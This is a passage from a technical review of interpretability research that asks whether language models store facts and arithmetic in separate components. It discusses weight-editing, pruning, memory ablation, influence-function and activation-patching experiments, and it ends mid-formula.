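Here λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues for **u**ᵢ and **v**ⱼ. The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until they had 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set *C*ᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. Suppose the eigenvalues of *G* are 5 and 1 and those of *A* are 4 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1. The first supplies 20 of the total of 30, so the edit would delete the other three. A threshold of 60 per cent can therefore remove far more than 40 per cent of the components.

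Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text for OLMo 2 7B, a 32-layer model whose training data is public. Before editing the weights, they checked whether the curvature ranking was related to memorisation. At the input to one late MLP, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1 per cent more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26 per cent more strongly to the other text.

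They then edited the MLPs in layers 23 to 25. In each MLP, they changed the two matrices that read from the residual stream, which act as the keys in the key-value account, and left the values unchanged. The ranking requires no examples of memorised text, but they used such examples to choose the layers and the threshold.

### What the edited model lost

These are some of the scores before and after the edit:

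| Ability | Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Passages from the training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Recitation | Historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Arithmetic | Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory | PopQA | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory | TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
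| Facts from a supplied text | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Facts from a supplied text | BoolQ | 86.3% | 85.4% | 99% |
| Logic | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The two versions of TriviaQA, with and without the relevant page, give the cleanest comparison. Before the edit, the model scored no higher with the page than without it. Afterwards, it scored about seven points higher with the page. The edit had evidently damaged the model's stored answers much more than its ability to understand a question and find the answer in a text.

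The loss was also quite specific to arithmetic. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while computer science stayed at about 26 per cent. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the largest losses were in counting objects (from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent) and multi-step arithmetic.

The shares in the last column aren't strictly comparable. Guessing would get half of the Boolean expressions right, since each is either true or false, but it hardly helps on GSM8K. The contrast remains after allowing for guesses, however. On BoolQ, which also has only two possible answers, the edited model kept about 98 per cent of its margin over chance. Recitation scores, on the other hand, can understate how much a model recalls, because one wrong token in 48 counts as a failure. A model that got each token right 95 per cent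 of the time, independently, would complete only 8.5 per cent of the passages. But the edited model's output differed from the original passages by about 70 per cent on average, so its errors went well beyond an occasional wrong word.

These results don't fit a division between facts and procedures. Evaluating "not (True) and False" and adding 36 to 59 both mean applying rules to inputs in the prompt. If a model kept its procedures in one part of the weights and its facts in another, removing memorised material should affect both tasks similarly. In OLMo, however, arithmetic fared more like recalling a fact from memory, while logic fared more like finding an answer in a supplied text.

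### Are sums stored as facts?

One explanation is that the model had stored the answers to sums much as it had stored the names of capital cities. Goodfire compares this to people's heavy reliance on memorised multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. The other explanation is that exact calculation depends on narrow directions in the weights that the model rarely uses for ordinary text. The edit would remove these directions along with the memorised text, whether or not they contained any stored answers.

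Merullo and colleagues say that they can only speculate about which is right. Their method could hardly settle the question, because it measures how often processing the training text requires a component, not what the component does. Suppose a model had one general adding mechanism, with a curvature of 500 whenever it processed a sum. If sums made up one passage in 1,000, its average curvature would be 0.5, the same as for the single memorised passage in the earlier example. Low curvature therefore can't distinguish a general but rarely used procedure from a memorised answer.

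For the same reason, the fact that arithmetic prompts activated these components doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations. The researchers compared how strongly several tasks engaged the sharpest and flattest directions in the edited layers. Compared with ordinary text, two-digit additions and subtractions engaged the flattest half more strongly relative to the sharpest tenth. Science questions with a supplied fact engaged the flat directions much less than memorised passages did. These differences matched the ranking of tasks by how much the edit harmed them. This is good evidence that the edit hurt arithmetic by removing parts that arithmetic uses, but both explanations predict that.

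The error analysis is more useful, though thin. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Goodfire concludes from this and similar examples that the losses on mathematical tests come largely from calculation errors. That seems likely, particularly as the edited model also did worse on simple two-digit problems, but the researchers don't report how often each kind of error occurred.

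The wrong answer to the sheep problem had the right hundreds digit and the wrong tens digit. The final 0 is uninformative because any sum of multiples of ten ends in 0. If the model had relied on a stored answer to the whole sum, one might expect losing that answer to produce a larger error. A partly correct answer fits better with the heuristic neurons and digit circuits that other researchers have found, where one part can fail while the others still work. But a damaged lookup could also return a neighbouring entry, and this is a single example.

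The researchers' example of improved logic is no evidence that the edit made the model reason better. The original model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as true, and the edited model correctly answered false. But the edited model got there by making two mistakes that cancelled out. It grouped the expression incorrectly and then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The scores do show that the model could still do logic after the edit.

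The factual errors suggest a way to choose between the explanations. The edit barely affected common relations, such as a country's largest city, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. (The researchers ranked relations by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.) If the model had stored sums individually, common ones such as 20 + 30 should survive the edit much better than rare ones such as 67 + 86. Merullo and colleagues don't break down their arithmetic results this way. A difference wouldn't be conclusive, since small or round numbers may also be easier to calculate, but finding no difference would count strongly against separately stored sums.

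Another test would be to remeasure curvature on text full of arithmetic. If the model uses one mechanism for every sum, that mechanism would now affect most of the sample, so it should rise to the top of the ranking and survive the edit. If the model instead stores sums separately, each would still affect only a few examples and should stay near the bottom.

A model can lose the ability to recite many passages and keep most of its arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask over individual weights to make a model forget chosen passages while still predicting other text well. BalancedSubnet cut exact recitation to 6 per cent on held-out passages from the same training text, while the model's score fell from 67.5 to 61.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 29.2 to 27.2 per cent on multi-step arithmetic. However, BalancedSubnet removed far less of the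 memorised material it hadn't been trained to forget, and the model could still complete 60 per cent of the historical quotations.

The model may still store sums, but the second explanation assumes less. It requires only that arithmetic use components that are rarely used in processing ordinary text, and the heuristic neurons seem to fit this description. For example, a neuron that supports results between 150 and 180 is useless for most prose. Such a neuron is also partly a product of memorisation, so the two explanations may overlap.

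The choice of layers makes the two losses harder to compare. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, late MLPs write the answer to a sum after about layer 17, while factual recall depends heavily on information gathered in early layers. If OLMo works similarly, editing layers 23 to 25 damaged the layers that complete sums but left much of the processing behind factual recall intact. Editing early layers might have reduced factual recall more than arithmetic. The results therefore do not establish that arithmetic relies more on memorised material than factual recall does.

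### Pruning mathematical ability

While the Goodfire edit removed arithmetic by accident, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tried to remove mathematical ability and leave everything else. They adapted a pruning method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and the size of the input it receives:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Christ and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, so a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 with an input of size 0.1 scores 0.2. They added up the scores over 500 mathematical problems, and separately over 500 questions of another kind. In each layer, they then set to zero the weights that were among the top scorers for mathematics but not for the other questions.

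Researchers tested five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, they removed 1.51 or 1.84 per cent of the weights, depending on whether the comparison questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or RACE, a test of reading comprehension. The model then lost nearly all its ability to solve GSM8K maths problems. Its scores on MMLU and RACE fell by about as much as when the researchers removed the same number of weights at random.

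The subtraction was essential because the models also lost their other abilities when the researchers removed all the top-scoring weights for mathematics. Most weights that score highly for mathematics evidently matter for other tasks too, and only a small share is specific to mathematics.

Christ and colleagues protected weights that scored highly on one of two tests, MMLU or RACE, which partly explains why pruning spared performance on that test. They therefore also tried the pruned models on tasks that had played no part in selecting the weights. The models mostly kept their performance on tests of common sense, such as PIQA and WinoGrande, but lost it on other mathematical tests, including the harder MATH problems. The method is thus unlikely to have found only weights for the style of GSM8K questions. However, the researchers tried eight different proportions of top-scoring weights and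 reported the one that worked best, which may make the separation look somewhat cleaner than it is.

They also found that the mathematical weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers, and suggested that models distribute mathematical reasoning throughout their parameters. This seems to conflict with the evidence that late MLPs write the results of sums, but the method favours an even spread because it selects the same proportion of candidates in every layer before the subtraction. GSM8K also requires much more than addition.

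The two experiments impaired mathematical ability in different ways. After the Goodfire edit, OLMo could still plan a solution but got the final addition wrong. After the pruning, Llama 3.2 1B could no longer write a coherent solution to a sample GSM8K problem. To solve a word problem, a model must read the story, choose the operations, write the steps in order and work out each result, and failing at any one of these would ruin its score. Christ and colleagues didn't test bare sums such as "36 + 59 =", so their results don't show whether the models had lost the ability to calculate or only the ability to organise a calculation.

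The evidence that facts survived is also indirect. MMLU is multiple-choice, and recognising the right answer may be easier than producing it. In the Goodfire experiment, the score for MMLU-Pro's history questions fell only from 34.7 to 33.1 per cent, while the same model's PopQA score fell by a quarter. A model that keeps its MMLU score might therefore still have lost many of the less common facts that it could once produce without answer choices.

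### Switching off a lookup table

In an ordinary model, researchers have to infer which weights hold facts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built a model with a separate memory, called Engram, that they could switch off (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026).

Engram is a very large table of vectors. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two tokens, and also the last three, into addresses in the table. The module fetches the vectors at those addresses and joins them into one vector **e**. It then compares **e** with the current residual stream vector **h** to decide how much of it to use:

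$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(\mathbf{h})^{\top}\,\text{norm}(W_K\mathbf{e})}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and *d* is the length of the vectors. The module multiplies a transformed version of **e** by α and, after a little further processing, adds it to the residual stream. If the stored vector doesn't suit the context, α falls towards zero and the vector has little effect.

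An ordinary model has no such table, so it has to build up the meaning of a name layer by layer. Cheng and colleagues cite an example from an earlier study, in which the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a country in the first layers, a royal title by the fourth and Diana herself only by the sixth. Engram can supply information about "Princess of Wales" in layer 2.

The main model had 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the memory. When the researchers suppressed the memory's output in a trained model and left the rest unchanged, scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their original values, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29 per cent. Reading comprehension scores fell to between 81 and 93 per cent. The contrast between stored and supplied answers is much larger here than in the Goodfire experiment.

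A model can know facts without a separate memory. A model with no such memory, but with the same number of parameters and the same training data as the Engram model, scored 48.8 per cent on TriviaQA. The Engram model scored 50.7 per cent with its memory on, and its retention of 29 per cent implies a score of about 15 per cent with it off. The model without the memory had stored much the same knowledge in its ordinary weights. The Engram model came to depend on its memory table because it was trained with the table throughout, so this result isn't evidence of how facts and calculation are arranged in a standard model.

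The ablation does not give a clear result for arithmetic, even within Engram. Cheng and colleagues focus on factual and reading tests because the rest of the model never learned to work without the memory, and this mismatch could add noise to tasks that mix several abilities. GSM8K is such a task, so a low score could mean that the table held sums, that it held information about words in the problem's story, or that later layers received unfamiliar vectors.

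Training a model with the memory improved its mathematics scores from 58.4 to 60.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.3 to 30.7 on MATH. The gain was slightly smaller on TriviaQA, at 1.9 points, and larger on BIG-Bench Hard, at 5.0. These figures compare two separately trained models, so they don't measure what either would lose if part of it were disabled. Cheng and colleagues argue that the gains arise because the table takes over routine lookup from the early layers and leaves more of the network free for reasoning. Their evidence is that the Engram model's vectors at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without the memory. If they are right, factual retrieval and reasoning normally compete for the same layers, even if they use different components within them.

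Engram's memory table would be a good place to look for stored sums. If each number is a single token, "36+59" fits within the three tokens the table can use as an address, so the table could hold information about the whole sum. It couldn't do this for the same sum in a word problem, where the numbers are further apart. If switching off the table hurt performance on bare sums much more than on word problems, the model had probably stored some of its sums there.

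### Do these results make a double dissociation?

Christ and colleagues come closest to showing one half of a double dissociation between facts and arithmetic. Their pruning removed mathematical ability and largely spared general knowledge, although their tests didn't isolate either calculation or recall. Switching off Engram's memory shows that factual recall can be separated from reading. It seems a natural candidate for the other half of the dissociation, but it gave no interpretable result for arithmetic.

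The Goodfire edit impaired both arithmetic and factual retrieval, but this is weak evidence about whether they share circuits. One curvature threshold can remove two unrelated sets of rarely used components, just as a stroke can damage two neighbouring regions with different functions. The edit impaired both abilities more than logic, but none of these studies found damage that ruined logic and left arithmetic and factual retrieval intact, so logic may be harder to disrupt with this kind of edit.

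Even clear evidence for both halves of a double dissociation would be hard to combine if it came from different models and tests. Christ and colleagues' subtraction could be run in both directions in one model, using closed-book questions and bare sums as the two sets. One version would remove weights that score highly only for the questions, and the other would remove those that score highly only for the sums. If each version ruined the task it targeted and spared the other, and initial accuracy was similar on both, that would be a double dissociation. The existing experiments make this result plausible but don't yet establish it.

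## Are facts and procedures learned from different training material?

Damaging parts of a trained model can show which ones it needs for a task, but not how it acquired them. A model might learn that Everest is the tallest mountain from documents that mention Everest, and learn to multiply from thousands of documents that contain multiplication. Arithmetic would then depend on training text differently than factual recall does, whether or not the two used the same parts of the model.

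### Estimating the influence of one document

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution to an answer would be to delete it, train the model again and see how much the probability of the answer changes. Nobody can do this for millions of documents. An *influence function* estimates the result using only the finished model. One common form is

$$I(d, a) = \nabla L(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

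Here *L*(*d*) is the model's loss on the document and *L*(*a*) is its loss on the answer. Each gradient ∇*L* lists how that loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the two gradients point the same way, learning to predict the document also makes the answer more likely, and the score is positive. A negative score means the document made the answer less likely.

*H* is the Hessian, the curvature matrix that Goodfire's researchers approximated to find memorised text. Multiplying by its inverse makes flat directions count for more, because a single document can move the model's weights further along them. Suppose both gradients are (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The first weight then adds 0.1 to the score and the second adds 10.

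*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, while the larger one solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. For each answer, the researchers ranked the same 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their estimated influence, counting only effects on MLP weights.

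### Answers for facts, methods for mathematics

For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero.

An answer's absence from the top 500 documents means little if none of the 5 million documents contained it. Ruis and colleagues therefore searched a random part of the collection. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the result of at least one step in a document ranked outside the top 500. The smaller model had evidently seen some of these results without depending much on the documents that contained them. For slopes and equations, the search found the results of only three steps, so the missing answers are much less informative for those questions.

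The influential documents for slope questions often explained the method instead. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. One document was a JavaScript function that divided *y*₂ − *y*₁ by *x*₂ − *x*₁.

If a document teaches a general method, it should help with many questions of the same kind. The researchers tested this by taking pairs of questions and correlating all 5 million documents' scores for one question with their scores for the other. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. As a control, they used questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, such as one that gave the slope of a line as −22 and then asked for the slope. That question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with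 the real slope questions.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table counts the pairs of questions whose correlation was higher than any that questions of that type had with unrelated ones:

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
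| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial similarities mainly explain the result for linear equations. Formatting also contributed to the other correlations. Two slope answers that were identical apart from the numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while a pair with different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55.

These results concern written reasoning more than calculation in a single pass. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered the whole text, including phrases such as "substituting the values into the formula". The researchers observe that the numbers seemed to contribute little to the correlations. A model could learn from code how to set out a slope calculation and still retrieve the result of 62 − 19 from memory. After memorised weights were removed from OLMo, it planned a solution correctly but added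 wrongly, which suggests that a model can lose accuracy in arithmetic and still be able to plan a solution.

### How reliable are the rankings?

Ruis and colleagues checked their method by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removing some of them and training it again. Accuracy was 57 per cent after removing 2,000 examples at random, and 38 per cent after removing the 2,000 that the method ranked as most influential. The method can therefore identify examples that affect accuracy, at least in a small fine-tuning set.

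It is less clear whether the scoring method works as well on the original training data. The two Cohere models were trained on the same data, but their document scores for the same question had an average correlation of only 0.02. Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger model relies on very different documents from the smaller one, but noise in the estimates could also lower the correlation.

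Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on small models trained from scratch. They removed all the training sentences that contained a fact or grammatical construction, and checked that a model trained without them failed where the full model succeeded. They then tested whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores in the full model. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or construction. One possible reason is that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens.

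If influential documents for a fact often don't state the fact, influential documents for a sum might not state its answer even when the model has memorised it, so a missing answer is weaker evidence against memorisation. The difference between 55 and 7.4 per cent still needs an explanation, but it doesn't measure how much each task depends on retrieval.

### Common numbers, better multiplication

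An earlier study seemed to point the other way. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers appeared in the Pile, the public collection of text used to train GPT-J. They then compared the model's accuracy on questions with the most and least common numbers:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{most common 10\%}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{least common 10\%}}$$

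These are the results when the prompt included two worked examples:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by frequency of first number | Gap by frequency of first number near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |

GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the less common numbers appeared millions of times in its training data, the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model with a proper method for multiplying should do about equally well on both.

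They make no causal claim, however, and common numbers may be easier to multiply because many are small or round. Comparing 24 with 23 largely controls for size, but 24 may still be easier because it has small factors, while 23 is prime.

Frequency could also affect accuracy without the model having memorised any products. A general procedure will give wrong answers if its inputs are imprecise, and a model might represent rarer numbers less precisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, provide some evidence that imprecise inputs lead to errors. They read numbers from models' input vectors with near-perfect accuracy, but the precision of those vectors still explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic.

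*Pythia* (2023) confirmed the pattern in models of similar ability. It introduced a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, and repeated the arithmetic tests at several stages of training. Accuracy was related to number frequency only in the larger models, because those with fewer than a billion parameters rarely answered correctly. For multiplication, the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers widened as training continued. In the same models, accuracy on the factual questions in TriviaQA also rose with how often the people, places and things in a question appeared together in the training data.

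How often phrases appear together in training data may matter more for recalling facts than for arithmetic. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to phrases in correct answers with how often those phrases appeared alongside related phrases from the question in the Pile, the models' training data. The relationship was strongest on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and strengthened as models grew only on that task. On GSM8K word problems, larger models departed further from the statistics of the Pile. But the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of those problems, so this result is weak evidence about successful calculation.

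Results from stronger models make it less likely that Razeghi and colleagues' finding holds for arithmetic in general. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found little or no effect of frequency on the arithmetic errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though it had to estimate frequency from the order in which the tokeniser acquired its tokens. Recent models also make too few errors on simple addition for frequency to have much effect. On Baeumel and colleagues' three-digit additions without carrying, two Llama 3 models scored 100 per cent and OLMo 2 7B scored 99. Even if all of OLMo's errors involved the rarest tenth of numbers, its accuracy on those would be at most about 10 points lower than on the rest. Multiplication leaves more room for an effect, since Llama 3 8B still missed about a quarter of the symbolic problems that Naganna and colleagues gave it. None of these studies repeats Razeghi and colleagues'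 multiplication test on a recent model with public training data.

### Training on procedures alone

Researchers can control what a model learns from instead of tracing a skill back to its source. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models first trained on abstract material, such as sequences of nested brackets, that contains no facts about the world. This training prepared models for multiplication better than training on ordinary web pages did. Different material helped with different skills. For example, nested brackets improved performance on a task that required recalling an item from the input, while some other abstract material did not.

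A model can thus learn something useful for calculation without learning any facts. But in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), similar material also improved scores on two tests of common sense, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so the benefits aren't confined to procedures.

### Which parts learn, and which parts forget

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, studied where a model learns each kind of material. For declarative learning, they used random sequences of 64 tokens, which a model can only memorise. For procedural learning, they used breadth-first and depth-first search, two ways of exploring a network of connected points. Breadth-first search visits all of a point's neighbours before going further, while depth-first search follows one path as far as possible before turning back. Each prompt described a network, and the researchers tested the model on networks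 it hadn't seen.

They measured memory in bits. Each random token is one of 2,048 possibilities and so carries 11 bits, which means the 63 tokens after the first carry 693 bits in total. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half is missing 1 bit per token, so it is counted as having memorized the other 10, or 630 bits in total.

They first trained a model with 25 million parameters on random sequences and breadth-first search together. They then trained it on either depth-first search or new sequences, changing only one kind of component each time. An attention head's query and key weights (QK) determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights (VO) determine what it copies from them.

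| Weights changed | Accuracy on depth-first search | Old sequences kept after learning it | New sequences learned, in bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 |
| VO | 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 |
| All MLP weights | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 |
| A QK-sized part of the MLPs | about 86% | 39% | 2.70 |

Attention weights learned the procedure best, and MLP weights learned the sequences best. Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation, although they compared learning rather than the effects of damage. The difference is one of degree, since every component could learn both. The MLPs nearly matched attention on depth-first search when all their weights could change, but they have almost four times as many weights as the query and key (QK) matrices.

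*Plasticity* is how readily a component learns something new, and *stability* is how much of the model's earlier learning survives the change. Changing a component can destroy stored sequences even if that component is poorly suited to storing them. VO stored new sequences less efficiently than the MLPs did, but changing VO to learn depth-first search destroyed more of the old sequences than changing the MLPs, and far more than changing QK. VO and QK learned depth-first search equally well.

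This is probably because the model needs VO to reach sequences stored in the MLPs. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model only on random sequences, reset one component to random values and retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences. When the set of sequences was small, the model recovered 42 per cent of its memory of the other nine-tenths after a QK reset, 35 per cent after a VO reset and none after an MLP reset. The model couldn't have inferred one random sequence from another, so the recovered ones must have survived in the components that weren't reset.

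Mixing a few old sequences into the training on depth-first search gave a similar result. When these amounted to 1 per cent of the original set, the share of memory that survived changes to VO rose from 19 to 76 per cent, while the share that survived changes to the MLPs rose only from 28 to 56 per cent. Damage to access is apparently easier to prevent or repair than damage to storage, which fits the account of fact retrieval in which MLPs supply information and attention delivers it.

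The differences in learning were larger in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. Changing only the MLPs let it learn 92.2 per cent of about 15,000 new facts, compared with 30.0 per cent for VO and 1.0 per cent for QK. On predicting the output of computer programs, the model reached about 29 per cent when only QK or only VO was changed, and 21 per cent when only the MLPs were. However, changing the MLPs for this task destroyed more factual knowledge than changing VO did, the reverse of the result in the smaller model.

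These results don't show that arithmetic is learned the way procedures are. To explore a network, the model must repeatedly find the right connection in its prompt, which attention is well suited to do. When Llama 3 8B adds, by contrast, attention brings the numbers to the last token and late MLPs do nearly all the remaining computation. Training on bare sums might therefore favour the MLPs, as training on random sequences did, even though addition follows a rule.

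### From documents to circuits

Even a perfect ranking of documents by influence would not show which circuits they had trained. Ruis and colleagues' factual questions about Everest and the chemical symbol for gold have different influential documents, because reading about Everest doesn't help a model recall the symbol for gold, but the model could still use the same attention heads to answer both. Similarly, a shop receipt and computer code could both strengthen the neurons that handle 6 + 9.

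One document can also train separate circuits. An encyclopaedia article might give the populations of two towns and then their total. Training on this article could change both the weights that store the populations and the weights that add them.

Influence scores hide this because they combine the effects on all the weights. Ruis and colleagues treated the layers as independent, however, so each of their scores is a sum with one term per layer:

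$$I(d,a) = \sum_{\ell} \nabla_{\ell} L(a)^{\top} H_{\ell}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\ell} L(d)$$

Reporting these terms separately for questions about capitals and for bare sums would show whether training documents affect the two tasks through different layers. It would not show any difference in attention unless the analysis also included the attention layers' weights.

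## What happens when a problem needs both facts and calculation?

Answering "What month is six months after August?" requires knowing the order of the months, which the prompt doesn't give, and moving six places along it. A person might number the months, add 8 and 6 to get 14, subtract 12, and recall that the second month is February. Someone else might picture the months on a clock face and move halfway round. A language model could also have memorised the answer, since there are only 144 combinations of starting month and interval from one to twelve months.

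Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, investigated how Llama 3.1 8B does it. There was good reason to expect the clock face, because Engels and colleagues had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle. On such a circle, going past December is no harder than going past June. The model's accuracy suggests that it was harder:

| Task | Answer within the first cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
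|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours on a 24-hour clock | 100% | 60.6% |

Questions that go past the end also involve larger numbers, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because the model correctly answered 97.2 per cent of plain additions with numbers up to 100.

### Swapping one part of the question

To find out where the model combines the month and the interval, the researchers had to change one without changing the other. Copying a whole residual stream vector from another prompt could change both. They therefore used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a small set of directions and swaps only the part of the vector that lies along them:

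$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_o + R\,(R^{\top}\mathbf{h}_c - R^{\top}\mathbf{h}_o)$$

Here **h**ₒ is the vector from the original prompt, **h**꜀ is the vector from the other prompt, and the columns of *R* are the directions. Training adjusts *R* until the swap has the intended effect. Suppose the original prompt is "two months after April" and the other is "six months after October". If the directions encode only the starting month, the model should answer "December" after the swap, which is two months after October.

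At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18 (of 32, numbered from 0), this worked in 93.4 per cent of tests for the starting month and 97.5 per cent for the interval. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer itself now worked in 85.2 per cent of tests. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The same thing happened at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums. This layer is close to the point where Yan found that the last token's vector begins to determine the answer in Llama 3 8B.

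A method that searches for directions with a particular effect might find ones that the model doesn't normally use. Moving information between tasks is a better test, because the researchers found the directions for each task separately and didn't select them for their ability to transfer.

### From 14 to February

If layer 18 produces a sum, the model should be able to use the 14 from "6 + 8 =" to answer a question about months. When Feucht and colleagues copied answer information from plain sums into month questions, the model tended to give the month that matched the sum, such as February for 14. It did so about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. Copying sums into questions about weekdays and hours gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time.

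They then copied information the other way, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. In over 60 per cent of these tests with months, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 (here, 14 or 114). It never answered with a month. The researchers suggest that the extra 100 appears because questions about months never require a hundreds digit, so the model doesn't represent one.

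This second experiment also distinguishes adding from moving around a circle of months. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so they would be the same point on a twelve-position circle. But when the researchers copied them into a plain sum, the model gave different numbers. Probes also did not reliably find the circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs.

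The model sometimes added correctly but still gave the wrong answer. For example, it gave the wrong month when asked what comes 20 months after October (June), but copying its internal state from that question into a plain addition problem produced 30, the correct sum of 20 and 10 (for October). Across the month questions the model got wrong, this kind of swap produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. Many of the errors must therefore arise after the addition, when the model converts the number back into a month. That step uses the stored order of the months, but for 30 it also requires subtracting 24, so the error isn't necessarily a failure to retrieve a fact.

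### Twenty-eight neurons

The sums in layer 18 have the circular structure that other researchers have found in plain arithmetic, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. These circles suit ordinary decimal numbers and not a twelve-month year, as the positions of 2 and 14 show:

| Period | Angle for 2 | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60° | 60° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 252° |

The researchers trained probes for these circles only on plain sums, then used the probes to steer the model on questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, "four months after March" gives a sum of 7, and moving the vector to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average but largely failed for "three months after January", and the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size to get a strong effect. The circles clearly affect the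 answer, but later layers may also use other information.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for neurons in layer 18 whose outputs pointed mostly along the directions that carry the answer to a plain sum. They found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. By the same standard, 16 neurons mattered for months and 15 for weekdays, and all of them were among the 28. The researchers chose the cut-off by eye, so the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary. The effects of removing the neurons are stronger evidence (the figures for months, weekdays and hours cover intervals of up to one full cycle):

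| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons switched off | Rest of the layer's neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The same 28 neurons matter for all four tasks, and the model can do without most of the others in that layer. Every other layer was still working, so this doesn't show that the 28 neurons are the whole circuit. Most of the remaining errors in plain sums came from problems with two large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

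Each of these neurons can multiply one reading of its input by another. In Llama's version of the MLP, a neuron adds

$$\text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}$$

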